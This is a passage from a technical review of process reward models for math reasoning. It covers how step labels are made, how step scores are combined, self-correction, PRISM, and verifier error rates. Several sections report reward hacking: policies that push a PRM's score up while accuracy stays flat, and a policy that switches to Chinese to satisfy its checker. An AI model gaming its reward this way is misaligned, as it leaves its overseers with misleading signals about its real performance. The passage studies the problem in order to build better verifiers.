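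The researchers conjecture two causes for the PRMs' failures. One is that PRMs give too little attention to earlier steps, so they accept a step that is fine in itself but doesn't follow from what came before. The other is that the failures come from rollout labels, because a strong completer can fill a gap or correct the order of the steps and still reach the right answer. If so, better completers could produce worse labels for these flaws.

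Neither explanation has been tested. A direct test of the second would be to train the same PRM on labels from weaker and stronger completers. The comparison with wrong-answer solutions can't settle the question, because those contain different mistakes, such as faulty arithmetic, which may be easier to spot. For general models, though, the researchers showed that changing the internal representation of the answer often reverses the verdict. That explanation fits a PRM that reads from left to right less well, because it scores the early steps before it reaches the answer.

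VAIR also provides little evidence about the faulty pens solution, because most of its items contain gaps or disorder rather than a wrong value that later steps use. The items with missing premises come closest, because the solution builds on a number that the question never gave.

### Learning from final answers without rollouts

Jia and colleagues also start from final answers, but their PRM learns on its own which step caused a failure. They treat a whole solution as wrong if any of its prefixes is wrong, because prefix labels can change from right to wrong but not back.

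The PRM estimates the probability pₜ that the prefix ending at step t contains an error. Training combines these estimates into one probability for the whole solution and compares it with whether the final answer was wrong. The obvious way to combine them is max-pooling, which takes the highest pₜ. When the researchers tried it, the PRM turned into an outcome model, with estimates that stayed near zero until the final step and then jumped. Its ProcessBench score rose at first and then collapsed. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the PRM could satisfy the training objective by judging that prefix alone.

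Their alternative is a weighted average in which higher estimates count for more:

P(solution is wrong) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_T p_T, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / [exp(p₁/α) + … + exp(p_T/α)]

T is the number of steps, and α controls how evenly the weights are spread, from max-pooling when α is very small to a plain average when it is very large. Suppose a PRM assigns error probabilities of 0, 0 and 1 to the faulty pens solution, detecting only the wrong answer. Max-pooling gives 1, a perfect result. The weighted average with α = 1 gives 0.58, so training pushes the PRM's estimates for the earlier steps up as well. If the PRM flags all three prefixes, the average is 1.

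The same pressure applies when the first two steps are correct and only the third is wrong, but in that case it pushes the PRM towards false alarms. The rest of the data limits this effect, because a correct opening such as 4 × 12 = 48 also appears in solutions with right answers, where the loss penalises flagging it, while 4 × 12 = 58 rarely does. Jia and colleagues prove that the true labels give the lowest expected loss if α is small enough and correct prefixes don't appear too disproportionately in wrong solutions. The proof doesn't show that α = 1, the value in their main experiments, is small enough. They chose it because it gave the best score on the MATH part of ProcessBench.

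For the main comparison, they took Math-Shepherd's solutions, discarded the step labels and kept only whether each answer was right. The table compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on this data with the same model trained on the original rollout labels.

| | Rollout labels | Weakest-link training |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on ProcessBench | 27.8 | 40.2 |
| Errors located, GSM8K | 42.5% | 51.2% |
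| Errors located, MATH | 18.5% | 33.4% |
| Errors located, OlympiadBench | 6.8% | 15.4% |
| Errors located, Omni-MATH | 4.2% | 11.3% |
| Correct solutions approved, Omni-MATH | 91.3% | 84.6% |

The step labels, which each required eight continuations, gave worse results than having no step labels. The new PRM still fails to locate almost nine in ten errors on Omni-MATH. Two other methods did better on that benchmark, but not on average.

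The approach works much better when the whole-solution labels are reliable. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a PRM on 30,000 PRM800K solutions, using only labels for whether a person had found an error anywhere in each solution. With a newer 4-billion-parameter model and α = 0.2, the PRM scored 64.3, close to the score of one trained on the full step labels, so a PRM can learn where errors are without step labels.

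The weakest-link rule fails when a solution reaches the right answer through wrong steps, because the faulty solution is then labelled correct in the training data. To measure the effect, the researchers replaced a fifth of the correct solutions with faulty ones that kept the label "correct". The score fell only to 62.0, so mislabelled solutions on that scale are unlikely to explain most of the gap between 64.3 and 40.2. The different base models and training solutions probably matter more.

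In one of the paper's examples, a solver counts the ways to seat 14 delegates and miscalculates 6 × 518,400 as 3,104,400 in step 3. The PRM assigns the four steps error probabilities of 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99. It flags the step with the mistake and also the last step, which only repeats the wrong number.

### Conditional rewards and reasoning states

*Linking Process to Outcome* (conditional reward modelling) estimates h(t), the probability that step t is wrong if all earlier steps were right. The probability that the whole solution is right is then the product of the values 1 − h(t). This is the product rule for step scores, with 1 − h(t) as the score. In reinforcement learning, each step's reward is log(1 − h(t)). If the PRM estimates h(t) as 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for the three steps in the faulty pens solution, the rewards are about −2.3, −0.05 and −0.05, so the multiplication step receives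 nearly all the penalty.

Unlike weakest-link training, this method needs to know where the first error is. Its accuracy in choosing among 128 solutions to MATH problems was 56.6% with that information and 38.2% without it, probably because the product is equally low whichever step is blamed for the error. The error positions came from Math-Shepherd's labels, and the paper defines a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. By that definition, the pens solution might go wrong only at step 3, and the large penalty would move there too.

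In reinforcement learning without access to the right answers, the policy trained with this method solved 77.8% of MATH problems, against 71.6% with a standard PRM. With the standard PRM, the reward rose quickly while the solutions became long and repetitive and their accuracy fell. The experiment doesn't show whether early mistakes played any part in this.

Gan and colleagues add the possibility of recovery. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: a break probability bₜ, that the step spoils reasoning that was valid so far, and a repair probability cₜ, that it fixes an earlier error. The probability gₜ that the reasoning is valid after step t is

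gₜ = gₜ₋₁ × (1 − bₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁) × cₜ

If the repair probability is always zero, this becomes the product from conditional reward modelling. Because each value depends on the one before, a final-answer label can also train the PRM's estimates for earlier steps. Preventing this lowered the ProcessBench score from 65.8 to 61.8, while removing repair lowered it only to 64.5.

In the reinforcement-learning test, the PRM supplied rewards only when every sampled solution to a problem had a wrong answer. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for training on final answers alone. Using a standard PRM trained only on human step labels gave 59.0%, slightly below the policy's 59.2% before training.

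## Long reasoning that corrects itself: early mistakes that are later withdrawn

Reasoning models write long solutions and often go back to correct a mistake. Suppose one of them solves the pens problem like this:

1. 4 × 12 = 58.
2. 58 − 8 = 50.
3. Wait, 4 × 12 is 48, so 40 pens are left.
4. 40 ÷ 5 = 8.

The answer is right and the reasoning that leads to it is sound. But a PRM that learned to treat every step after the first error as wrong would score the steps at about 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and the solution would rank no higher than one that ends with the wrong answer of 10 pens.

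Better labels for steps 3 and 4 solve only part of the problem, because the solution's score also depends on how the step scores are combined. If the PRM scores the four steps 0.1, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, the minimum is still 0.05 and the product is about 0.005. Only the last-step rule gives the solution the high score it should get. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their weakest-link principle holds only for reasoning without backtracking. They outline an extension in which later steps can change or delete earlier ones, but haven't tested it.

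An early mistake is still a bad sign, because many are never repaired. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks where step-by-step computation helps. But on VisualPuzzles, one such benchmark, only 23.0% of the reasoning models' solutions with a detected failure reached the right answer.

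### Errors that spread and errors that stop

*Beyond the First Error* tests existing PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. The solutions in one set contain no mistakes, and those in the other contain mistakes that the solver corrected. The table shows how often each PRM judged the solutions correct.

| PRM | No mistakes | Corrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
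| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd | 79% | 27% |

Math-Shepherd rejected almost three-quarters of the corrected solutions. The Qwen PRM's 88% is harder to interpret because a PRM that approved everything would score 100% on both sets, and the Qwen PRM misses many errors in other tests. It may have accepted the corrected solutions because it failed to detect the mistakes rather than because it detected the corrections.

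The researchers propose two rules for labelling the steps after a mistake. Under "error propagation", a step is wrong if it builds on the mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach. Under "error cessation", a step is right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach that has no errors.

In one of their examples, the task is to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. Briana ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, a speed of 1.6, but step 5 divides time by distance and gets 0.625. Steps 6 and 7 use that number to put Carla second. Step 8 rechecks all the speeds but repeats the reversed division and marks the calculations as correct. Step 9 corrects the speed to 1.6 and puts Briana second. Under the rules, steps 5 to 8 count as wrong and steps 9 to 11 as right. A PRM therefore can't simply reward phrases such as "let's recheck", because a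 step that rechecks earlier work can repeat the mistake, as step 8 does.

To build the training data, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write long solutions to competition problems. OpenAI's o1 then labelled every step, producing 1.7 million training samples. Its prompt included the correct answer and the two rules. Human annotators who checked labels on the test solutions accepted 96.3% of o1's, compared with 66.8% of GPT-4o's. The annotators also saw each model's reasons for its labels, which may have made them more likely to agree.

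### What the extra labels add

The new PRM was much stricter than the Qwen PRM. Of the steps it accepted, 15% were wrong, compared with 37% for the Qwen PRM. But it rejected 19% of correct steps, while the Qwen PRM rejected 3%. When it chose among 64 solutions per problem, it was right on 81.6% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 77.8% for the best older PRM.

Most of that improvement may come from training on long solutions rather than from the labels after the first error. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained one PRM on all the labels and a second on the same solutions only up to the first error. The first PRM chose right answers for 79.2% of the MATH problems and the second for 78.0%. A third PRM, also trained only up to the first error but with extra solutions to match the first PRM's number of labels, reached 79.2% as well. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition,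 the first PRM got seven right, the second six and the third five.

These tests can't show whether the extra labels help a PRM recognise a correction. The researchers used the last step's score as the solution's score, and their labelling prompt marks the last step right if its answer is right, so best-of-N selection mostly tests how well the PRM judges answers. The paper doesn't report step-level accuracy for the PRMs that stopped at the first error.

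Self-correction also makes rollout labels less reliable. In *Beyond the First Error*, two completers gave the same label to only 79% of steps, and they agreed less on longer solutions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* has a language model read each successful continuation from a step and label the step wrong if the continuation corrects a flaw in it.

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *ReasonFlux-PRM* that existing PRMs also struggle to select long reasoning as training data. They used each PRM to pick 1,000 solutions from 59,000 and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on each selection. With Math-Shepherd's selection, the model solved 67.8% of MATH problems, slightly fewer than with a random selection (68.4%). Selections by the largest Qwen PRM raised this to 77.0% when the PRM scored the long reasoning and 77.8% when it scored only the tidy final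 write-up. That 0.8-point difference is too small to show that backtracking caused the PRMs' difficulty.

### PRMs and ORMs across 14 subjects

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared PRMs and ORMs in 14 subjects, including law, physics and history. They trained two versions of each, one that outputs a number and one that writes out its checking first. In mathematics, the PRM that outputs a number chose better answers than the matching ORM, but across the 14 subjects the two did about equally well. Of the four models, the ORM that writes out its checking did best across the 14 subjects, and the PRM that does so did worst.

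The researchers attribute part of this to self-correction. As evidence, they cite the PRMs' particularly poor results on "aha" solutions, the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Increasing the models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse.

But many of these solutions may contain no correction, since two mistakes can cancel out or an unjustified step can happen to be true. The test also treats approval as the right verdict because the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team used 259 of the same solutions but counted it as a success when a PRM located the wrong step. A PRM that found every mistake would therefore get a perfect score in that study and zero in this one. The result shows that PRMs reject flawed solutions with right answers, which is often what their developers want. It doesn't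 show that PRMs fail to follow corrections.

### Does the error grow with length?

Lee and colleagues also prove that a PRM's error grows with the number of steps, T, under certain assumptions. They use the product rule for both the true score and the PRM's estimate of it. On a logarithmic scale, the products become sums and the errors at each step add up. If Δ is the total error on that scale, then

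average of Δ² ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

Here σ² is the minimum average variance of the errors per step. Errors more than k steps apart are unrelated, and ρ limits how strongly two errors can offset each other. If σ² is 0.04 and none of the errors are related, the typical error for a 25-step solution is at least 1, so the score is typically off by a factor of at least about 2.7. For 100 steps, the factor is at least about 7.4.

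For an ORM, the corresponding result is an upper limit that doesn't depend on T. The two results rest on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Plausibility |
|---|---|
| If the final step is right, all earlier steps are right | False for self-corrected solutions, and for 15.3% of ProcessBench |
| A PRM's errors on a given solution vary by at least σ² per step on average | Reasonable for a PRM that writes out its checking, which differs from run to run. A PRM that outputs a number gives the same solution the same score every time, so the variation would have to come from elsewhere, such as retraining |
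| Errors more than k steps apart are unrelated | Doubtful, because a PRM that misses an early mistake may misjudge every step that uses it. Errors in the same direction would only increase the total, though |
| Nearby errors don't offset each other enough to stop the growth (σ² > 2kρ) | Possible, but the study doesn't measure it |
| The variance of an ORM's error has a limit that doesn't depend on length | Uncertain, since long solutions may be harder to judge as a whole |

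The ORM's limit also includes its systematic bias, and the assumptions allow that bias to grow with length. The contrast between PRMs and ORMs is therefore partly assumed rather than proved.

The first assumption rules out self-correction, so the proof applies to long solutions without backtracking and can't explain why PRMs reject corrected ones. The proof also multiplies the step scores, whereas the experiments use the minimum. A simpler calculation supports the same concern for the minimum. If a PRM has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each correct step, it rejects 40% of correct ten-step solutions and 92% of correct 50-step ones.

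The experiments give mixed support. PRMs lost more accuracy than ORMs as solutions got longer. Across the 14 subjects, the PRM that writes out its checking gained less over a majority vote where solutions were longer (a correlation of −0.61), but the correlation was only −0.06 for the PRM that outputs a number. Another reason for the stronger correlation, according to Lee and colleagues, is that their filter had removed many long solutions from the first PRM's training data.

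### Critical errors

One way to separate harmful mistakes from harmless ones is to ask whether the solver ever recovers. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, have a language model compare a failed solution with a reference solution and find the first "critical error". A critical error has to pass two tests:

- It is a factual or logical mistake that derails the current line of reasoning.
- No later step corrects or disputes it.

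In the pens problem, 4 × 12 = 58 is a critical error if the solution ends with 10, but not if a later step changes the 58 to 48. The first step is identical in both cases, so a PRM that reads from left to right can't apply the second test when it scores that step. It can only estimate how likely a correction is.

The first error that makes a long solution fail often comes late. In the failed solutions that Yang and colleagues examined, more than 60% of these errors came after the 50th step.

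They also tested whether replacing the mistake would rescue the solution. For 334 problems that a small Qwen model had failed to solve in 128 attempts, the model wrote a better step with the reference solution in view. It then continued 32 times from each of three points:

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| After the mistake | 29 | 0.07% |
| Just before the mistake | 31 | 0.07% |
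| After the replacement step | 80 | 1.56% |

Going back to just before the mistake barely helped, because the model still couldn't produce a correct next step. On problems this hard, a PRM that located the mistake perfectly would not help much by itself.

When a model can solve the problem, the amount of faulty reasoning it has to continue from matters more. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cuts failed solutions to competition problems at ten points and has the model continue 16 times from each. In the solutions it plots, the model often succeeded from the early cuts but rarely from the late ones. Some early cuts may come before the mistake, so this doesn't show how well the model recovers from early mistakes.

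### Early and late failures in phone agents

In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured recovery more directly, using AI agents that operate Android phones. They restored 312 failed attempts to the state around the first error and had 18 models continue from there. "Rewinding" puts the agent back just before the error, and its gain is the improvement over continuing after the error. "Injection" leaves the error in place and takes one recovery action for the agent. Its gain is the difference in results between taking an action from a successful recovery and taking one from a failed recovery.

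| Steps before the error | Gain from rewinding | Gain from injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 8.76 points | −1.01 points |
| 4 to 6 | 7.67 points | 7.55 points |
| 7 or more | 3.41 points | 5.86 points |

Rewinding helped most after early errors, while injection helped only after later ones. This shift was 12.22 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 20.8) and appeared in 17 of the 18 models. The researchers suggest that an agent loses little progress to an early error, so a second attempt takes little work, whereas after a late error it mainly needs the right next action.

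If the same holds for mathematics, detecting an early mistake promptly is useful because a search can go back and try again. But rewinding may matter less in mathematics than on a phone. An error on a phone changes the state of the device, and an agent may have to undo it, whereas a solver can write a correction such as "4 × 12 is 48" and carry on.

### Too much sensitivity to early mistakes

A PRM can be too sensitive to early mistakes or not sensitive enough. For example, two solutions to the pens problem might both begin with 4 × 12 = 58, but one carries the 58 through to the wrong answer, 10, while the other corrects it and reaches the right answer, 8. A PRM that misses the mistake may accept the first solution, and one that keeps its scores low after any mistake will reject the second.

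Benchmarks that plant an error and force the later steps to follow from it contain only solutions in which the mistake is never withdrawn. A PRM that never raises its scores again after a mistake would do very well on them, yet it could reject much of what a reasoning model writes. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) uses a more realistic design, inserting an unhelpful thought at the start of a model's reasoning and then letting the model continue freely, so it can recover. These solutions could be used to test whether a PRM can tell withdrawn mistakes from ones the model kept.

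Training on inserted errors has a similar limitation. Lim and colleagues tested a reward model trained on errors inserted into correct phone tasks. It picked the better of two actions in 91.5% of cases from the dataset it was trained for. When both actions came from agents trying to complete or rescue a task, it was right in 52 of 100 cases, about as often as guessing.

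## PRISM: what missed mistakes do to answer selection and training

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that missed errors do more harm than false alarms, because a missed error steers a search, or a policy in training, towards wrong reasoning, while a false alarm makes a search take longer. The paper's training method, PRISM (Precision Ranking for Improved Step Modeling), accepts more false alarms in return for fewer missed errors.

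### Where the leniency comes from

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69.3% of the steps labelled wrong in *PRMBench*, a benchmark with planted errors. Some of those steps are correct but redundant. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the result to an imbalance in training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are right but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because one wrong step makes a solution wrong even if many of its other steps are right.

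The usual training loss, cross-entropy, fits each step's label separately. If nothing in a step's text suggests that it is right or wrong, the score that minimises the loss is the overall share of right steps, 0.73. The score falls below one half only if the evidence favours "wrong" by a factor of more than 2.7. A step like 4 × 12 = 58 looks like ordinary work, so a PRM that doesn't do the multiplication will accept it.

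This explanation fits the Qwen PRM only loosely, because its team trained it on their own filtered labels rather than on PRM800K. An experiment in the same paper also suggests imbalance explains little. When the researchers trained the Qwen PRM further on equal numbers of right and wrong steps, the share of wrong steps it accepted fell only from 69.3% to 67.3% with the usual loss. It fell to 61.8% with a loss that compares the steps in pairs.

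Not all PRMs are lenient. GenPRM-7B, which writes out its checks, accepted only 26% of the wrong steps, but it also rejected 48% of the correct ones.

### How a missed error enters training

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy writes step y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the PRM's score. Training then tries to maximise

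average of r(y) − β × average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one step to another can't improve the total, so r(y) − β log[π(y) / π₀(y)] must be the same for every step. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Agrawal and colleagues stress the exponential, which can turn a small excess in a wrong step's score into a large rise in its probability.

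Suppose a policy starts the pens problem with 48 in 80% of its attempts and with 58 in the other 20%, and β is 0.1. The scores below are invented.

| Score for 4 × 12 = 48 | Score for 4 × 12 = 58 | Probability of writing 58 after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.005% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 13% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 29% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 99.9% |

In the second row, the PRM misses the mistake, but training still makes the mistake rarer because the right step scores slightly higher. A missed error raises the probability of a wrong step only when the right alternatives score lower. The worst result, in the last row, requires both a missed error and a false alarm. The formula depends on differences between scores, so it doesn't support the researchers' view that false alarms leave the policy unharmed.

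It also covers one step at a time, so it leaves out any reward for the smooth steps after the 58. Agrawal and colleagues don't test whether a policy learns to reason confidently from an early mistake, and they don't record where in a solution the missed errors occur.

### A ceiling on best-of-N

Their main theoretical result concerns answer selection. Suppose a share p of a policy's solutions are right, and a checker accepts or rejects each whole solution. It accepts all the right solutions and a share α of the wrong ones, and best-of-N picks at random from those it accepts. With enough samples, there is almost always an accepted solution to pick, so accuracy settles at the share of accepted solutions that are right:

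ceiling = p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If p is 0.3, accuracy can't exceed 0.38 when α is 0.69, or 0.48 when α is 0.47. With a lenient checker, accuracy gets close to its limit after only a few samples. When α is 0.69, the checker accepts 78% of all solutions, so three samples include at least one accepted solution 99% of the time, and further samples barely raise accuracy.

According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), when a program picks from N samples, missed errors can lower accuracy by at most N × α. If α is 0.01 and N is 8, the loss is at most 8 percentage points. With few samples, a strict checker therefore works almost as well as one that never accepts a wrong solution.

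The values 0.69 and 0.47 match the step-level rates before and after PRISM training, but α in the formula is a rate for whole solutions. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports solution-level rates for other kinds of checker. A language model that checked its own answers to OlympiadBench problems flagged 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. With p at 0.3, the ceiling is then between 0.32 and 0.33, barely better than picking at random. Public tests for computer programs flagged 82% to 91% of failures, which gives a ceiling of about 0.70 to 0.83 at the same p.

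The formula also assumes yes-or-no verdicts, but best-of-N with a PRM usually picks the solution with the highest score. If wrong solutions score 0.6 and right ones 0.95, this method picks a right one even though both would pass a threshold of 0.5. *Checking the Checkers* cites a theoretical result that the limit in such cases depends on how the checker performs at very strict thresholds.

### Do false alarms only slow the search?

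If the checker also rejects a share b of the right solutions, the ceiling becomes

ceiling = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)α)

When α is zero, this formula equals 1 for any b below 1, so false alarms only increase the number of samples needed. For example, with p at 0.3 and half the right solutions rejected, ten samples give 80% accuracy instead of 97%, and 20 samples give 96%. When α is above zero, b affects the result no matter how many samples are drawn. The paper's appendix derives an expression with both rates, but the theorem covers only cases where one of them is zero.

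By the formula, the odds that an accepted solution is right are p / (1 − p) multiplied by (1 − b) / α. Rejecting half of the right solutions therefore halves these odds, as does doubling α.

Missed errors lower the ceiling much more than false alarms do when the checker is strict, but only slightly more when it is lenient. If p is 0.3 and both error rates are 5%, the ceiling is 0.89. Raising the missed-error rate α to 10% lowers it to 0.80, while raising the false-alarm rate b to 10% lowers it by about half a percentage point. But for a checker that accepts 69.3% of wrong solutions and rejects 4.3% of right ones, five more points of missed errors lower the ceiling by 1.6 points, and five more points of false alarms lower it by 1.2.

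*Checking the Checkers* describes a similar balance in reinforcement learning. Training methods that compare solutions with each other learn from the difference between the average reward for right solutions, 1 − b, and the average for wrong ones, α. If the checker's errors are random, the strength of this signal is 1 − b − α, so a one-point rise in false alarms weakens it as much as a one-point rise in missed errors. The survey reviews an experiment by Rad and colleagues in which the signal strength was 0.3 in two settings. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were missed errors, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

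*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on programming tasks with random verifier errors, using 25 combinations of false-alarm and missed-error rates. The best average reward was 0.896 with 50% false alarms and 5% missed errors, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. But it was lower with 50% false alarms and 15% missed errors (0.860) than with those rates swapped (0.886). Each combination had essentially one training run, and the paper concludes that the results don't establish whether it is generally better to avoid false alarms or missed errors.

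A PRM's errors are not random, though, and a policy can learn to produce whatever the PRM wrongly accepts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows that the average rate of missed errors may be a poor guide to training results. The experiment's checker accepted numerical answers within a certain distance of the right one. Halving this range to cover only answers above or only answers below the right one lowered the initial rate of missed errors but made the training results worse, probably because the one-sided range consistently pushed the policy towards answers that were too high or too low.

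Systematic false alarms can also change what a policy learns. *Checking the Checkers* describes a policy that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

### How PRISM changes the PRM

PRISM trains a PRM on pairs of steps that could follow the same prefix, one right and one wrong. The loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(score of the right step − score of the wrong step)

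where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the right step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, the usual loss treats 0.80 as a large error and pushes it hard towards 0. The paired loss depends only on the gap of 0.05 and pushes to widen it. The researchers argue that this interferes less with what the PRM has learned about good steps, since a wrong step often has much in common with a right one.

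Human labels in PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the researchers used later steps from a solution as wrong candidates for an earlier position. In the pens problem, 4 × 12 = 48 would be the right first step, and 48 − 8 = 40 would count as wrong because it comes too early. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. The added pairs train the PRM to detect missing or misplaced steps, but 48 − 8 = 40 is correct arithmetic, so such a pair doesn't train it to catch a wrong value like 58.

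Training starts with pairs whose two steps the PRM already scores far apart and moves on to closer ones. The researchers discard pairs in which the wrong step scores higher because they consider such pairs too hard to learn from reliably. These are the cases in which a missed error would push a policy the wrong way under the training formula above. After this and other filtering, about 132,000 of the 220,000 pairs remain.

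Results on PRMBench show which parts of the method matter:

| Version of the Qwen PRM | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Paired loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| The same pairs, easier ones first | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| Usual loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| PRISM (paired loss, 132,000 pairs, easier ones first) | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

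The order of training makes little difference. Most of the improvement comes from combining the paired loss with the larger set of pairs. The table lists the original PRM's false-alarm rate as 4.3%, but it also reports that this PRM accepts 95.4% of correct steps, which would imply a rate of 4.6%.

PRISM's gains were largest for errors that tend to come early. The score rose from 55.0 to 66.0 for circular arguments and from 57.7 to 62.4 for missing conditions, the two kinds of planted error with the earliest average positions in PRMBench. It hardly changed for contradictions between steps, and it fell from 78.5 to 75.6 for confidently worded errors, which come latest. This is encouraging for catching early mistakes, but PRISM may have improved on circular arguments and missing conditions because its training pairs with misplaced steps resemble them, rather than because they come early.

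### The price in false alarms

Of every 1,000 PRMBench steps, about 160 are wrong. PRISM catches about 36 more of these than the original PRM, but it also rejects about 70 more correct steps. The paper's plot of both error rates across thresholds shows a better trade-off for PRISM, so a stricter cut-off doesn't fully explain the difference.

Over a whole solution, the extra false alarms add up. Suppose every solution has ten steps, each wrong solution contains exactly one wrong step, and a program rejects any solution with a flagged step. If the PRM's errors are independent and 30% of solutions are right, the step-level rates have these effects:

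| | Original PRM | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 64% | 26% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 47% | 14% |
| Ceiling on accuracy | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Chance of accepting at least one of 8 solutions | 99.7% | 78% |
| Accuracy with 8 solutions, picking at random if none passes | 0.37 | 0.41 |

PRISM has a higher upper limit but needs more samples to approach it. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

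On the natural errors in ProcessBench, the gain disappears. After three rounds of PRISM training, the share of first errors that the PRM located rose by 2 to 6 percentage points in each collection. But the PRM also approved a smaller share of correct solutions, down from 85.5% to 72.6% on OlympiadBench, and its average F1 score fell from 73.0 to 72.3. The paper's abstract reports better F1 scores on both benchmarks, but its ProcessBench results show only that the PRM became stricter.

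The paper also tries to prove that the paired loss reduces missed errors without increasing false alarms. The proof assumes that the loss raises the scores of correct steps and lowers those of wrong steps by the same amount. But PRISM produced three times as many false alarms at the same threshold, and it would have produced fewer if the scores of correct steps had risen.

### Results in search

Agrawal and colleagues report that their largest improvements were 22% in guided search and 33% in best-of-N. They tested four small policies, including a Llama model whose solutions differ from those the PRM was trained on, on mathematics and programming problems. The main mathematics test used only 100 problems.

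The experiments don't test the ceiling formula directly, because the program didn't pick a single accepted solution. It added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. Suppose 30% of solutions give the right answer and 20% share the most common wrong one. Even if a checker accepts 69% of wrong solutions and 96% of right ones, the right answer's total will be about twice the wrong one's, so the right answer will almost always win with enough samples. False alarms remove votes and missed errors add them, which can still do harm but doesn't impose the theorem's ceiling.

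### The training run

The researchers also trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, against each PRM using GRPO, which samples a group of solutions to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GSM8K accuracy was 42.5% with PRISM and 31.2% with the original PRM. The paper presents this as a substantial gain but doesn't give the policy's scores before training, so it doesn't show whether either PRM improved the policy.

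Two other papers help fill that gap. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports a run against the original Qwen PRM with the same six scores, so it is almost certainly the same run. It also reports training the same policy on checked final answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for the base version of the model with no reinforcement learning.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AIME |
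|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen PRM | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 0 |
| PRISM | 42.5 | 15.8 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Checked final answers | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 | 7.4 | 15.3 | 0 |
| None (base model) | 55.7 | 29.6 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 0 |

Outside GSM8K, the differences between the two PRMs are small. PRISM gained eight problems out of 500 on MATH-500 and did slightly worse on Minerva and OlympiadBench. On GSM8K, it closed a little over a quarter of the gap to training on final answers.

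The policy trained with PRISM scored below the untrained base model on every benchmark except AIME, where both scored zero. The comparison isn't exact, because VeriGate's policy started from a version already trained to follow instructions, and VeriGate tested its models differently from Zeng and colleagues. Training on final answers gave 59.0 on MATH-500 in Zeng and colleagues' tests but 39.8 in VeriGate's. On GSM8K the two results are close (74.4 and 71.1), so these differences are less likely to explain why the base model scored 55.7 there and the PRISM policy only 42.5. Training against either PRM probably made the policy worse, though less so with PRISM.

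Reward hacking is the likely cause. *VeriGate* shows the PRM's score rising quickly during training while accuracy stays almost flat, and *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports the same pattern with other PRMs. On a set of hard problems, the policy trained against the Qwen PRM received an average score of 0.51 from that PRM but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, and it answered 1.7% of the problems correctly.

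Replacing the Qwen PRM with Math-Shepherd did much less harm, and the policy scored 36.2 on MATH-500. In PRMBench, Math-Shepherd accepted fewer wrong steps than the Qwen PRM but rejected nearly half of the right ones. This fits the claim that missing errors harms training more than rejecting correct steps does, though the two PRMs differ in many other ways.

The damage also depends on the policy and on how developers use the scores. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained against the Qwen PRM reached 92.0 on GSM8K, close to the 92.3 it reached with final answers. The small policy reached 71.0 when the researchers used the PRM only on problems where every sampled answer was wrong.

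### False acceptance in robot training

*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) controlled the two error rates separately, which none of the PRM experiments did. It trained simulated robot arms on tasks divided into steps, such as reaching a lever, making contact and pulling it. A checker, called a gate, decides when the robot has finished a step. When the gate accepts a step, the robot gets a bonus and training switches to the reward for the next step.

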